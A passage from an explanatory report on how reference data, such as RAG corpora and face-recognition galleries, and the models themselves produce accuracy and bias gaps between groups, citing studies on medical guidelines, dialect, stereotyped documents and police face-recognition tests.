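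CORAL often searched Indonesian as well as Sundanese for questions about West Java, and Indonesian documents made up more of the final evidence when Sundanese ones were scarce. For cultures with little text, choosing which languages to search raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.6%, and rewriting the search raised it to 61.8%. Accuracy was still 11 points lower than for cultures with plenty of text, compared with 13 points lower when the system searched everything.

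The model that controls the search had 235 billion parameters and the one that writes the answers had three billion, so some of the gain may come from the larger model adding its own knowledge when it rewrites a search. CORAL also cannot find what nobody has recorded, and Lee and colleagues note that encyclopedias often leave out informal customs and recent local rules.

### Guidelines from another country

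When two countries share a language, the language of a document does not show which country's patients it applies to. For example, American guidelines recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years. British guidance recommends routinely offering one only when that risk is at least 10%. An AI system that relies on a corpus of American guidelines would therefore give a British doctor the wrong advice for a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk.

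The example comes from *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google study. The researchers compared the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, on 82 topics where the advice differs. They turned the differences into 731 pairs of invented cases, with one case per region in each pair, and tested seven of Google's Gemini models on them. The table shows how often the models' plans followed the right region's advice. The first two rows are calculated from the reported average differences.

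| What the model received | US cases | International cases |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 69% | 58% |
| Web search results | 69% | 62% |
| The right region's edition | 82% | 77% |

Even without documents, the models favoured American practice, and web search reduced the accuracy gap between American and International cases only from 11 points to about 6. When the researchers supplied the wrong region's edition, every model did worse than with no guideline. On these topics, a corpus with only the US edition would therefore give about 82% accuracy for American cases and less than 58% for International ones, a gap of at least 24 points. The gap over all medical questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose topics on which the editions disagree.

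For International cases, the models sometimes applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment while using British terms, such as the emergency number 999, so a user may not notice the error.

Gemini models also wrote and graded the cases. The researchers calibrated the grading against doctors' ratings of other cases, but say the regional cases still need independent validation. Both editions mainly reflect rich countries' health systems, so the study provides little evidence of how either would serve a poor country.

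An AI system can fail an unusual patient even when it has the right guideline, because it may apply the document's advice for common cases instead of its advice for rare ones. In one case, a patient had back pain and weakness in the foot, for which the guideline calls for an immediate MRI scan. The strongest model ordered the scan in most runs when given only the relevant section, but when given the full guideline, it usually applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain and delayed the scan.

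Retrieval also depends on how much the user already knows. When the same model chose up to five guidelines by title, it found the right one for 97% of treatment questions, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but for only 56% of questions that asked for a diagnosis from symptoms.

Operators in poorer countries often have to rely on foreign documents. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that searches 87 documents offline on a phone. The collection includes guidance from the World Health Organization, Britain and the United States. Its local documents mainly cover training, competency and service standards, so much of the medical advice comes from elsewhere. The language model is therefore instructed to prefer options that are available locally.

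A coverage figure means little unless readers know what standard the evaluator used. In Ren's audit, the combined results of seven retrievers included something relevant for 96.5% of questions based on cases from Kenya. On a different set of questions, the phone's own retriever put a complete and specific passage in its top three results only 70% of the time.

The documents did not improve the assistant's average answer either. On the Kenyan cases, its answers contained 33% of the key facts without documents and 28% with them. Ren attributes this mainly to the small language model using the documents poorly, although answers were more specific when the corpus had the right passage. The assistant works only in English for now, because nobody had evaluated an earlier version that also used Swahili.

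### When the model abstains and when it guesses

When the right passage is missing, the language model can either decline to answer or guess. In the invented example, the right passage reaches the model for 85.5% of the majority's questions and 45% of the minority's. The table compares two models. Without the passage, one always declines to answer, and the other guesses 60% of the time, always wrongly. Both are assumed to attempt an answer whenever they have the passage.

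| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, model abstains | 79% | 7% | 15% |
| Minority, model abstains | 41% | 4% | 55% |
| Majority, model guesses | 79% | 16% | 6% |
| Minority, model guesses | 41% | 37% | 22% |

If the model abstains, the minority loses most of the service but gets few wrong answers. People who receive no answer can look elsewhere, and the operator can count the unanswered questions. If the model guesses, more than a third of the minority's questions get a wrong answer, which may look as convincing as a right one. Someone may then miss a deadline or take an unsuitable drug.

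Published figures can still hide the problem when a model abstains. The model correctly answers 92% of the questions it attempts from each group, so its accuracy on answered questions looks equal. The difference appears only in the answer rate, which is 85.5% for the majority and 45% for the minority. An operator that publishes both figures, as the Government Digital Service did for GOV.UK Chat, would need to break each down by group.

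Models often guess even when told not to. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40% to 99% of such questions. The two that guessed least, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, also refused 18% and 27% of the questions that the documents did answer. Larger models may be better at judging whether the documents contain the answer.

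An AI system can give more wrong answers with incomplete documents than with none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Joren and colleagues (2025) in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10% with no documents to 66% with documents that were insufficient to answer the question.

Alternatively, an operator can check the passages before the language model sees them. Chen and colleagues built a small program that scores whether a set of passages is enough to answer a question. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set, it scored the sufficient one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading language model given the same task. If the score is low, the operator could search more widely or tell the user that the corpus has no answer.

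Misleading documents are harder to guard against than missing ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes tests in which small models received either no useful evidence or a passage in which the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), research has found that telling small models to abstain works when the documents lack the answer, but not when the documents point to a wrong one. A guideline from the wrong country probably causes the same problem. The American rule on statins gives a clear answer for the woman with diabetes, and the model can identify it as the wrong rule only if it has information about where she lives and which country the document is for.

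## What happens when only the documents or only the wording of the question changes?

Stereotyped documents can make a language model's answers more stereotyped, and documents chosen to counter stereotypes can make them less so. Rewriting a question in another dialect can push the right document further down the search results. Researchers have shown both effects by changing only the documents or only the question in a RAG system. Most experiments that change the documents measure how answers treat the people they mention, while those that change the question measure how well the search serves the people who ask.

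### Adding biased documents to a corpus

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) kept the questions, search method and language models the same and varied how much of the corpus was biased. Many of their questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. One describes a parent deciding whether to lend a car to a child or to an elderly mother, and asks who was reckless. The text does not say, so the right answer is "not known". Other BBQ questions include enough information to determine the answer.

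The researchers made biased documents by attaching stereotyped answers to questions that had no clear answer, and fair ones by attaching the correct answers to questions that did. They built six corpora, with biased documents making up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and gave the model the five documents closest to each question. With most models, the answers became more biased as the share of biased documents rose, and 20% was enough to produce biased answers. The main models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 2, are now far out of date.

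For questions with enough information, the researchers calculated bias like this:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

A score of 1 means every counted answer was stereotyped, and −1 means none was. For questions without a clear answer, the result is multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Refusals count as unbiased answers, so a model can look fairer by refusing. For example, 40 stereotyped answers and 40 opposite ones give a score of 0, but adding 20 refusals lowers it to −0.2.

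The Llama models looked less biased than the GPT models on BBQ, but they answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and the smaller one refused about 10% even without documents. The researchers suspected that the Llama models had not understood the questions. A low bias score therefore means little without the accuracy and refusal rate.

Biased documents about one group could also affect answers about another. GPT-4o's answers about race became more biased when the corpus contained biased documents about nationality or sexual orientation, even though the documents about race were fair. With GPT-4o mini, different categories had this effect, and answers in some categories became less biased. Each category had at most 100 examples, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

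In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) found a more consistent spillover when they gave two models stereotyped documents that did not cover the type of bias in the question. The table shows the results for questions without a clear answer. A higher score means more stereotyped answers.

| Type of bias in the question | GPT-3.5, no documents | GPT-3.5, stereotyped documents | Qwen-7B, no documents | Qwen-7B, stereotyped documents |
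|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 6.7 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Physical appearance | 26.3 | 30.1 | 10.8 | 23.5 |
| Nationality | 17.8 | 24.1 | 11.8 | 17.0 |

Five of the six scores rose and one did not change. All the scores were lower when the question contained enough information, but five of the six still rose. An operator who removed only nationality stereotypes could therefore still get more stereotyped answers about nationality.

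### Biased answers from a fair corpus

Hu and colleagues also found that a corpus with no biased documents could make answers more biased than no corpus. In the borrowed car example, a model answered "not known" without documents and "the elderly mother" with five fair ones. Across the BBQ questions, the GPT models chose "unknown" less often and stereotyped answers more often with fair documents than without any. The researchers think the documents made the models more confident.

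The experiment's design may have contributed to this. The published version by Hu and colleagues reproduces some of the documents, and each of those ends by naming a person as the answer. A model that copied the pattern would stop answering "unknown". The documents were also not neutral. One describes a Honduran man who tries to trick the narrator into sending money. The documents counted as fair because their text supported the answer. Ordinary web pages might have a weaker effect.

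In another test, the models predicted whether American students had high or low reading scores, and the corpus contained records of other students. Using the real records increased the difference between the predictions for girls and boys. The researchers count this as a loss of fairness, but if girls in the records did score higher on average, more accurate predictions could also increase the difference.

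### Documents that reduce stereotyping

Retrieval can also reduce bias if the operator chooses the documents for that purpose. For *CatRAG* (2026), Ranjan, Grover and colleagues built a corpus of short statements such as "A substantial fraction of nurses are men". They tested it with a small Llama 3 model on 1,000 BBQ questions about gender. Their bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by the number of questions.

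| Method | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor changes to the model | 48.9% | 0.63 |
| Documents only | 65.3% | 0.24 |
| Changes to the model only | 70.5% | 0.15 |
| Both | 81.2% | 0.01 |

The changes to the model weaken the links between gender and occupation in the numbers that represent words. Each method helped on its own, and combining them helped most.

The gain from the documents is less certain than it appears in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, the unmodified model's accuracy on the gender questions is 52.3%, which would reduce the gain from 16 points to 13. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "Not enough information" if the evidence was insufficient, which may have helped. Structured prompts alone gave 71.2% accuracy and a bias score of 0.16, better than the documents alone.

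The bias score also counts some correct answers as biased. The unmodified model scored 0.63 for bias but had an error rate of 51%, so some of its stereotyped answers must have been correct.

Parihar and Cheng (2026) also reported benefits from retrieval in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems: When External Context Helps and Reasoning Hurts*. They measured a Llama 3 model's bias before and after retrieval, and again when it reasoned step by step.

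If a corpus already contains offensive text, changing the prompt may help more than filtering the documents. Hu and colleagues tested this with a corpus of only toxic dialogue. GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 0.062 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. An instruction meant to reduce bias lowered the average to 0.034, and a second version of the instruction lowered it to 0.049. Two automatic filters lowered it to 0.051 and 0.055. Even with filtering, the model's replies were more toxic than with no documents.

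### Changing which documents reach the model

An operator can also change how the system ranks documents without changing the corpus. Fairness-aware ranking gives a group's documents a fairer share of the top search results. Kim and Diaz (2024) applied this idea to RAG in *Towards Fair RAG* by giving relevant documents equal exposure. Treating documents fairly in this way does not ensure that the answers treat groups of people equally.

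Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how the documents at each position affect the answer. Their gender questions offered a man and a woman who both fitted the description, and the model had to choose one. They divided the corpus into documents about men and documents about women, and set the probability that each position in the results would go to one group or the other. They then estimated the bias of the answers from a weighted sum:

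w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_k b_k

Here b₁ is the bias of the documents in first place, and w₁ is how strongly that position affects the answers. The researchers estimated the weights separately for each language model and each number of documents. Each position had less influence as the number of documents grew. Some weights were negative, so putting documents about one group in those positions pushed the answers towards the other group.

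The researchers' algorithm, FARO, uses these weights to choose the most relevant documents while limiting the predicted bias. It substantially reduced bias in most of the tests, which covered gender and political bias in four open language models. The weighted sum predicted the bias of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings. An operator would still need to check the answers and to estimate the weights again after changing the language model.

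Equal treatment is easy to define here because both candidates are valid. When a question has one right answer, aiming for equal numbers of men and women could make the system less accurate. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a system refusing every question would have a bias of zero.

Operators may also disagree about what counts as fair. In *Fair RAG*, Haque, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that they can adjust their calibration method to different definitions of fairness "with minimal utility loss".

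### Gaps that cancel out across topics

An overall bias score can hide opposite biases on different topics. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested a system on questions that each named a man and a woman who were both correct, so the right answer was "both". The system favoured women in questions about human rights and men in questions about actors and filmmakers.

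For each topic t, the gap g_t is the share of questions for which the system named only the man, minus the share for which it named only the woman. Park and colleagues average the sizes of these gaps over T topics, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

average gap = (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_T|) / T

In an illustration with five topics, the gaps averaged −0.0004, which looks almost perfectly fair, because positive and negative gaps cancelled out. The average of their absolute values was 0.0175.

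To reduce the gaps, the researchers changed only the re-ranker, which chooses the five documents that the language model receives. For each topic, they measured which gender the system favoured. They then gave the language model one document at a time and recorded which person it named. They used these results to train a separate re-ranker for each topic to favour documents that supported the neglected gender. A penalty kept its scores close to the original ones, which helped preserve accuracy.

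The table shows the results for nine topics in RoMQA, a collection of questions with several right answers.

| Re-ranking method | Average gap | Accuracy | Topics corrected in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original re-ranker | 0.0169 | 55.1% | – |
| Trained to produce correct answers | 0.0170 | 56.1% | 3 of 9 |
| Equal numbers of documents about men and women | 0.0193 | 55.4% | 2 of 9 |
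| One adapted re-ranker for all topics | 0.0175 | 55.5% | 6 of 9 |
| Separate re-ranker for each topic | 0.0083 | 55.2% | 8 of 9 |

Separate re-rankers halved the average gap while raising accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training for correct answers raised accuracy by one point and left the gap almost unchanged. An operator who tracked only accuracy would prefer the second system and would not notice that the first had narrowed the gap.

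Accuracy cannot reveal the gap because it does not measure whom the wrong answers leave out. Suppose a system answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, and 40 of its wrong answers name only one person each. Its accuracy is 55% whether those 40 answers name 20 men and 20 women or 40 men.

The gaps in this experiment are small. On an average topic, the system named one gender alone 1.7 more times per 100 questions than the other, and the adaptation reduced this to 0.8. Both people named were correct, so the experiment measures who gets mentioned, not whether women and men who use the system get equally good answers.

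Balancing the documents did not help on RoMQA, partly because the documents do not fully determine the answer. The retriever found the woman's article more often on eight of the nine topics, but the system still favoured men on four. Correcting every topic in the same direction made some gaps worse. For actors and filmmakers, the gap in favour of men grew from 0.021 to 0.050.

The method also worked on a second set of questions, even though all the training questions came from RoMQA. The average gap fell from 0.0156 to 0.0094, and accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.2%. Balancing the documents also worked better there, reducing the gap to 0.0112 and raising accuracy to 92.1%. About a third of the original top documents in that corpus were not about people, so the balanced lists may have helped simply by containing more useful documents.

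Park and colleagues kept only topics whose direction of bias was reproducible within each set of questions, although the favoured gender sometimes differed between the two sets. Topics with a less consistent bias might be harder to correct. Results also varied with the language model. With the much larger Llama 3 70B, adaptation reduced the average gap on RoMQA from 0.030 to 0.020, which was still larger than the smaller model's gap before adaptation.

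### The same health question in two dialects

People often word their questions differently from the documents they search. An embedding model should match a question to a document by meaning, but the numbers it produces also depend on the wording. A keyword search depends directly on shared words, so it can miss an unfamiliar spelling.

*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of writing questions in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English associated with Black Americans. The corpus contained 112,165 doctors' replies to questions on a health website. Software rewrote 4,999 questions from mainstream English into AAL, producing three versions of each. The corpus and the medical content were meant to stay the same. Every question had a reply in the corpus, so missing coverage cannot explain any difference.

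The researchers also compared 647 real questions that a classifier had labelled as AAL with 659 that it had labelled as mainstream English. The two sets came from different patients, so they differed in content as well as dialect. The researchers then used GPT-5 mini to translate the real AAL questions into mainstream English and repeated the search with the translations.

Each search's score is 1 divided by the rank of the doctor's original reply, so first place scores 1, second scores 0.5 and tenth scores 0.1. The first two columns below show how much lower the average score was for AAL. The third shows how much translation raised it.

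| Retriever | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, real questions | Gain from translating real AAL questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

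All six retrievers did worse with AAL in both comparisons, although the gap for BGE on real questions was not statistically significant. A gap of 0.05 would result if the right reply fell from first to second place in one search out of ten.

The rewritten questions probably exaggerate the effect of dialect. One begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored". The software also changed "I" to "she" in some questions and garbled words, for example turning "might" into "mat". A retriever may do worse because of these errors rather than features that AAL speakers use. The researchers relied on earlier checks of the software by AAL speakers, who had not reviewed these medical questions.

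The researchers tested whether vocabulary alone explained the gap by adjusting for how typical each question's words were of AAL. This barely changed the results for rewritten questions, with the gap for Nemotron falling only from 0.051 to 0.046. A simple classifier could identify a question's dialect from the retrievers' internal representations with a score of about 99%, though errors from the rewriting software may have made that easier.

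The average gap across the six retrievers was about 1.7 times as large for real questions as for rewritten ones, but it was smaller for BGE and more than three times as large for Qwen3.

The translation results suggest that for some retrievers, dialect is not the main reason for the larger gap. With Qwen3, Octen and OpenAI's model, translating the AAL questions made no significant difference. Tang and colleagues estimate that natural AAL changes the average score of these stronger retrievers by at most about 0.015. Most of their gaps of 0.06 to 0.08 would then come from other differences between the questions. The AAL questions were shorter and more often contained words such as "periods" and "baby". Translation helped BGE, Nemotron and BM25, so dialect seems to matter more for them.

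This conclusion depends on the translations being accurate. GPT-5 mini may have added or removed medical details, and language models sometimes misunderstand AAL. But if the topics are the main cause, translating the questions will not help these patients much, and the operator will need to improve retrieval for the topics they ask about.

The group labels are also uncertain, because the classifier assigned them based on the writing and the researchers did not know who the patients were. For example, it labelled "bipolar type 2 can be cure?" as AAL, but someone still learning English could equally have written it. The results for real questions may therefore partly reflect how retrievers handle non-standard English in general.

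The experiment also counts only the original doctor's reply as correct. Another reply in the corpus might answer the question just as well, or a higher-ranked one might be dangerous. No language model wrote an answer from the results, so the study does not measure how often patients would have received worse advice. If a model received the top five documents, a fall from first to second place might not matter, but a fall from fifth to sixth would remove the original reply.

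### Questions that signal political views

Tang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on political news. They used about 17,000 articles, with equal numbers from left- and right-leaning outlets for each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning question about the same aspect of a story. In a pair on the minimum wage, for example, one question was about how an increase would reduce poverty and the other was about how it would harm employment and small businesses.

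All six retrievers returned more articles that matched the question's political leaning. In the top ten results, the share of right-leaning articles minus the share of left-leaning ones was 0.023 to 0.045 higher for right-leaning questions. This is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in roughly every four to nine searches.

The same tendency appeared in 2,552 questions from two political forums on Reddit, where two language models had agreed on each writer's likely politics. Among the relevant articles, the difference ranged from 0.07 to 0.20. After adjusting for vocabulary, the remaining difference for BGE and Qwen3 was too small to distinguish from zero.

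These political differences are harder to call a failure than those in the health experiment, where the patient needs the same reply whichever dialect the question is in. Someone who asks about the costs of a higher minimum wage may be best served by articles about its costs, even if most of them come from right-leaning outlets. Tang and colleagues worry that such results could reinforce people's existing views, but they did not test whether readers' views changed.

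## How can one tell whether the reference data or the model is at fault?

An evaluator can tell whether the reference data or the model is at fault by running each model on each version of the data and comparing the gaps between groups. This tests the claim that some subgroup failures come from the reference data and that a different collection would remove them without any change to the model. The main objection is that the collection only exposes or magnifies a weakness the model already has.

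### The objection that the model is the real cause

The objection is partly right about face galleries. The model always contributes to the watchlist imbalance effect, in the sense that an uneven gallery matters only if the model confuses strangers from the same group more often than strangers from different groups. If the false match rate (FMR) were the same for every pair of strangers, everyone would have the same false positive identification rate (FPIR), whatever the mix of groups. The iris algorithm that Howard and colleagues tested did not give higher scores to pairs of strangers of the same race or sex, so an uneven gallery should make little difference to it.

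But a model can have this tendency equally for every group, in which case a gap appears only when the gallery is uneven. The tendency comes from the model, but the makeup of the gallery determines which group it harms.

The objection is weaker for document collections, because no retriever can find a passage that is not in the corpus. A language model may still produce the answer from its training, but systems such as GOV.UK Chat instruct the model to answer only from the retrieved passages.

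### Running each model on each gallery

In a crossed design, the evaluator tests every combination of model and reference data. The example below uses the gallery formula with 10,000 people and an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 between groups A and B. Model 1, from the earlier example, has an FMR of 1 in 100,000 within each group. Model 2 is the same except that its FMR within group A is four times as high.

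| Model | Gallery | FPIR for A | FPIR for B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% A, 50% B | 5.4% | 5.4% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% A, 10% B | 8.7% | 1.9% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 50% A, 50% B | 18.5% | 5.4% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 90% A, 10% B | 30.3% | 1.9% | 16 |
| 2 | 10% A, 90% B | 4.8% | 8.7% | 0.55 |

Comparing rows that differ only in the gallery or only in the model separates the two effects. With model 1, switching from the balanced gallery to the one that is 90% A raises the ratio from 1 to 4.6. Keeping the balanced gallery but switching to model 2 raises it from 1 to 3.5. Making both changes raises it to 16, about 4.6 times 3.5.

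A single test cannot show whether the gallery or the model is at fault. A ratio of 3.5 could come from model 2 with a balanced gallery or from model 1 with a gallery that is about 84% A. An evaluator could calculate which is more likely from the gallery's make-up, but many operators do not record it.

The last row is the best evidence against the objection. Model 2 is worse at telling people in group A apart, yet group B has more false positives when group B makes up 90% of the gallery. If the gallery only magnified the model's weakness, group A would still have more false positives. Drozdowski and colleagues found this reversal in real photographs when they searched a gallery that was 90% men.

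The comparison works only if the evaluator keeps everything else the same, including the probes and the size of the gallery. The evaluator should set one threshold for each model and use it for every gallery. Adjusting the threshold for each gallery to produce the same overall FPIR would mix the effects of the gallery and the new threshold.

### Why the blame cannot be divided once and for all

In the example, the share of the gap attributed to the gallery depends on whether the evaluator changes the gallery or the model first. The gap between the groups' FPIRs is zero with model 1 and a balanced gallery, and 28.4 percentage points with model 2 and the gallery that is 90% A.

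| First change | Gap after the first change | Added by the second change | Gallery's share of the final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery | 6.8 points | 21.6 points | 24% |
| Model | 13.2 points | 15.2 points | 54% |

Both calculations are correct. The gallery adds more points when the model is already worse for group A, because each extra person from A in the gallery is then more likely to cause a false match. Of the 28.4 points, 8.4 appear only when both changes are present, and the results give no basis for attributing those points to one cause.

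A more useful question for an operator is how much each available remedy would help. Balancing the gallery would reduce the largest gap from 28.4 points to 13.2, and replacing the model instead would reduce it to 6.8. The two reductions add up to more than the whole gap, so they cannot be shares of it. The cheaper remedy may be the better choice even if it removes fewer points.

### What the police tests rule out

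The National Physical Laboratory tested one algorithm, Cognitec's, on one gallery, whereas a crossed design would test several algorithms on several galleries. The gallery held equal numbers of photographs from each of the six groups, so unequal group size can't explain Black women's high false positive identification rate (FPIR), but other features of the gallery might.

Repeated photographs are one possible explanation. The 180,000 photographs show about 116,000 people, but the laboratory doesn't say how many of those people are in each group. A group with fewer repeats has more distinct faces, and so more possible lookalikes.

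The totals limit how much repeated photographs could matter. In the most extreme case, all 30,000 photographs of Black women would show different people, leaving about 86,000 people in the other five groups, or an average of 17,200 per group. If extra photographs of the same person added no risk, Black women would have about 1.7 times as many possible false matches as the average of the other groups. At a threshold of 0.80, their measured FPIR was more than five times the other groups' average. By the gallery formula, repeated photographs alone therefore could not produce the gap if the model's error rates were equal across groups.

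Photo quality is harder to rule out. If the custody photographs of one group were darker or less sharp, the algorithm might confuse those faces more often. Age could also explain part of the gap if the Black women in the test were younger than the other women, because younger volunteers had a higher FPIR than those over 41. The laboratory reports ages for the gallery as a whole, with a median of 31, but not for each group.

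Testing a second algorithm on the same photographs helps show whether the data or the model is at fault. When the National Physical Laboratory ran Idemia's algorithm on essentially the same gallery, the gap between Black women and White people was much smaller. Photo quality, repeats and ages were the same in both tests, so they don't produce a gap as large as Cognitec's with every algorithm. Most of the difference between the two results must come from the algorithms.

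The photographs may still have contributed. Cognitec's algorithm might be more sensitive to poor lighting than Idemia's, in which case either better photographs or a better algorithm would narrow the gap. To find out, the laboratory would need to rerun Cognitec's algorithm on a gallery with better photographs.

### Comparing algorithms with different thresholds

A fair comparison of algorithms also needs equivalent settings. Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, and the laboratory warns that thresholds from different algorithms are not directly comparable. Its thresholds for Cognitec run from 0.70 to 0.90, while Idemia's scores for true matches ranged from 3,981 to 18,922, and there is no known way to convert between the two scales.

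An evaluator can instead compare the algorithms at thresholds that give similar overall FPIRs. The match is only approximate here because the laboratory did not choose its settings for this purpose. It reported Idemia's results at overall rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The nearest Cognitec rate is 2.7% for both 2% and 5%, and 13.1% for 10%. Because the size of a gap depends on the threshold, the conclusion should also hold at more than one setting, as it does here. At an overall rate of 10%, Idemia's FPIR was 15.6% for Black women and 7.8% for White people, a ratio of 2. At 13.1%, Cognitec's rates for the same groups were 38.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 16.

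The procedures also differed slightly. Some photographs could not be processed, which left 179,916 references for Cognitec and 180,183 for Idemia. For 28 probes with odd results, the testers could mark the eyes by hand and rerun Cognitec's search. Neither difference is large enough to account for the contrast.

The National Physical Laboratory also tested Corsight's algorithm with the same volunteers and custody photographs, but took the probes from street video, so both the algorithm and the probes differed from the Cognitec test. At an overall FPIR of 2.9%, the rate was 7.0% for Black people and 0.3% for White people, much like Cognitec's results at a similar overall rate. The two algorithms may share a weakness, or the similarity may come from the volunteers and gallery that both tests used.

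Black women had the highest FPIR with all three algorithms at these settings, although Idemia's differences were not statistically significant. Finding the same pattern with every algorithm does not rule out a fault in the data if they all searched the same data, so evidence from other photographs is more useful. NIST's tests with American mugshots also found a much higher FPIR for Black women than for Black men with many algorithms, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to the London photographs caused the pattern.

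A fourth algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, showed no demographic variation in searches of stored photographs, according to *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. This result is informative only if the tests included searches for people who are not in the gallery, because Cognitec's algorithm would also appear to perform equally across groups in mated searches (those for people who are in the gallery) without a threshold.

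Different versions of one algorithm would make an even closer comparison. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5, the one police use, had "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Cognitec was then selling version 5.9. Running that version on the laboratory's gallery would show how much of the gap the upgrades remove.

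### Swapping the parts of a RAG system

A RAG system has at least two models, the embedding model and the language model. An evaluator can change one part at a time and compare each group's accuracy before and after.

| Test | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Give the language model no documents | What it already knows about each group's questions |
| Supply the right passages by hand | How well it uses the passages for each group |
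| Keep both models and change the corpus | The effect of missing and competing documents |
| Keep the corpus and change the embedding model | The retriever's contribution |

Supplying the right passages to the language model is often the most informative test to run first. In the earlier invented example, the system answers 79% of the majority's questions correctly and 41% of the minority's. With the right passages, accuracy would be 92% for both groups, so the language model is not the reason for the gap. If a gap had remained, the language model would have been using the passages less well for one group, as small models did in the tests by Ki and colleagues.

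The evaluator can then add the missing documents to the corpus and leave the retriever unchanged. The minority's accuracy would rise from 41% to 69%, because the retriever finds the right passage for 75% of covered questions and the model answers 92% of those correctly. The remaining 23 points below 92% are due to the retriever. Here too, the share of the errors attributed to the corpus and to the retriever depends on which is fixed first. Fixing the retriever first would raise accuracy by only 14 points, because it cannot find documents missing from the corpus.

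To test the model separately, one must give it a passage containing the answer for every question, including those where the retriever failed. Amiraz and colleagues measured the language model's accuracy on questions where it had received such a passage. Those questions may be easier than the rest, and the selection may differ between groups.

The study is still close to a crossed design, because it tested two embedding models with every pairing of question and document language. With BGE-M3, accuracy was 37 points higher for Arabic questions than for English ones when the law was available only in Arabic, but there was no gap when the law was available only in English. With M-E5, the same change in document language reversed the gap, from 45 points in favour of Arabic questions to 32 points in favour of English ones. All the searches used a mixed-language corpus, so these figures do not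 show what would happen if every document were in one language.

The test without documents needs the most caution because it may overstate how much the model's own knowledge helps when retrieval fails. Irrelevant passages can make a model do worse than it does without any passages, as seemed to happen with the legal questions in the same study.

### Varying all three parts

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, varied the language model, the embedding model and the corpus. One set of questions could be answered with either a man or a woman, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" The researchers measured bias from −1, where every answer or document is about a man, to 1, where every one is about a woman. They measured the language model's bias without documents and the embedding model's bias from the top document it retrieved. They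 then described the whole system with a simple equation:

system bias = s × embedding model's bias + language model's bias + ε

Here s measures how strongly the retrieved documents influence the answers, and ε covers other effects, such as irrelevant documents. The researchers trained embedding models with different degrees of bias and connected 20 of them to each of six language models. The system's bias rose roughly linearly with the embedding model's bias.

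The largest language model, Llama 405B, had a bias of −0.57 without documents (negative values favour men) and −0.64 with documents retrieved by the original embedding model, whose own bias was −0.25. The answers became balanced only when the embedding model had a bias of 0.32 in favour of women, so a retriever that treated both groups equally would have left the answers skewed towards men.

The same figures show why a test without documents doesn't fully measure the language model's contribution to the bias. A straight line through the two results puts the system's bias at about −0.36 when the retrieved documents are balanced, much weaker than the −0.57 the model showed on its own. Merely receiving documents seems to have changed the model's answers.

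The corpus and the embedding model are even harder to separate. The researchers' measure of the embedding model's bias includes any bias in the corpus, because a retriever can return only documents that are in the corpus. To vary the corpus alone, they built a small corpus of 352 documents, half about men and half about women, and then changed the proportions. The system's bias changed linearly with the corpus's bias when they used the original embedding model, but not when they used one they had trained heavily to favour women. The effect of the corpus therefore depends on the embedding model, and an evaluator who tested only one embedding model could miss this.

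These results concern the people mentioned in the answers. The same swaps could measure accuracy for different groups of users, but the straight-line relationship might not hold in that case.

### Formal attribution methods

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two populations' overall rates into parts when both their make-up and their group rates differ. Two countries, for example, may have different age structures and different death rates at each age. The same method can divide a gap in a RAG system's accuracy.

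As before, P is the share of a group's questions for which the right passage reaches the language model, and a and g are the accuracy with and without it. Subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the majority and the minority, and a bar means the average of the two groups' values:

gap = (P₁ − P₂)(ā − ḡ) + P̄(a₁ − a₂) + (1 − P̄)(g₁ − g₂)

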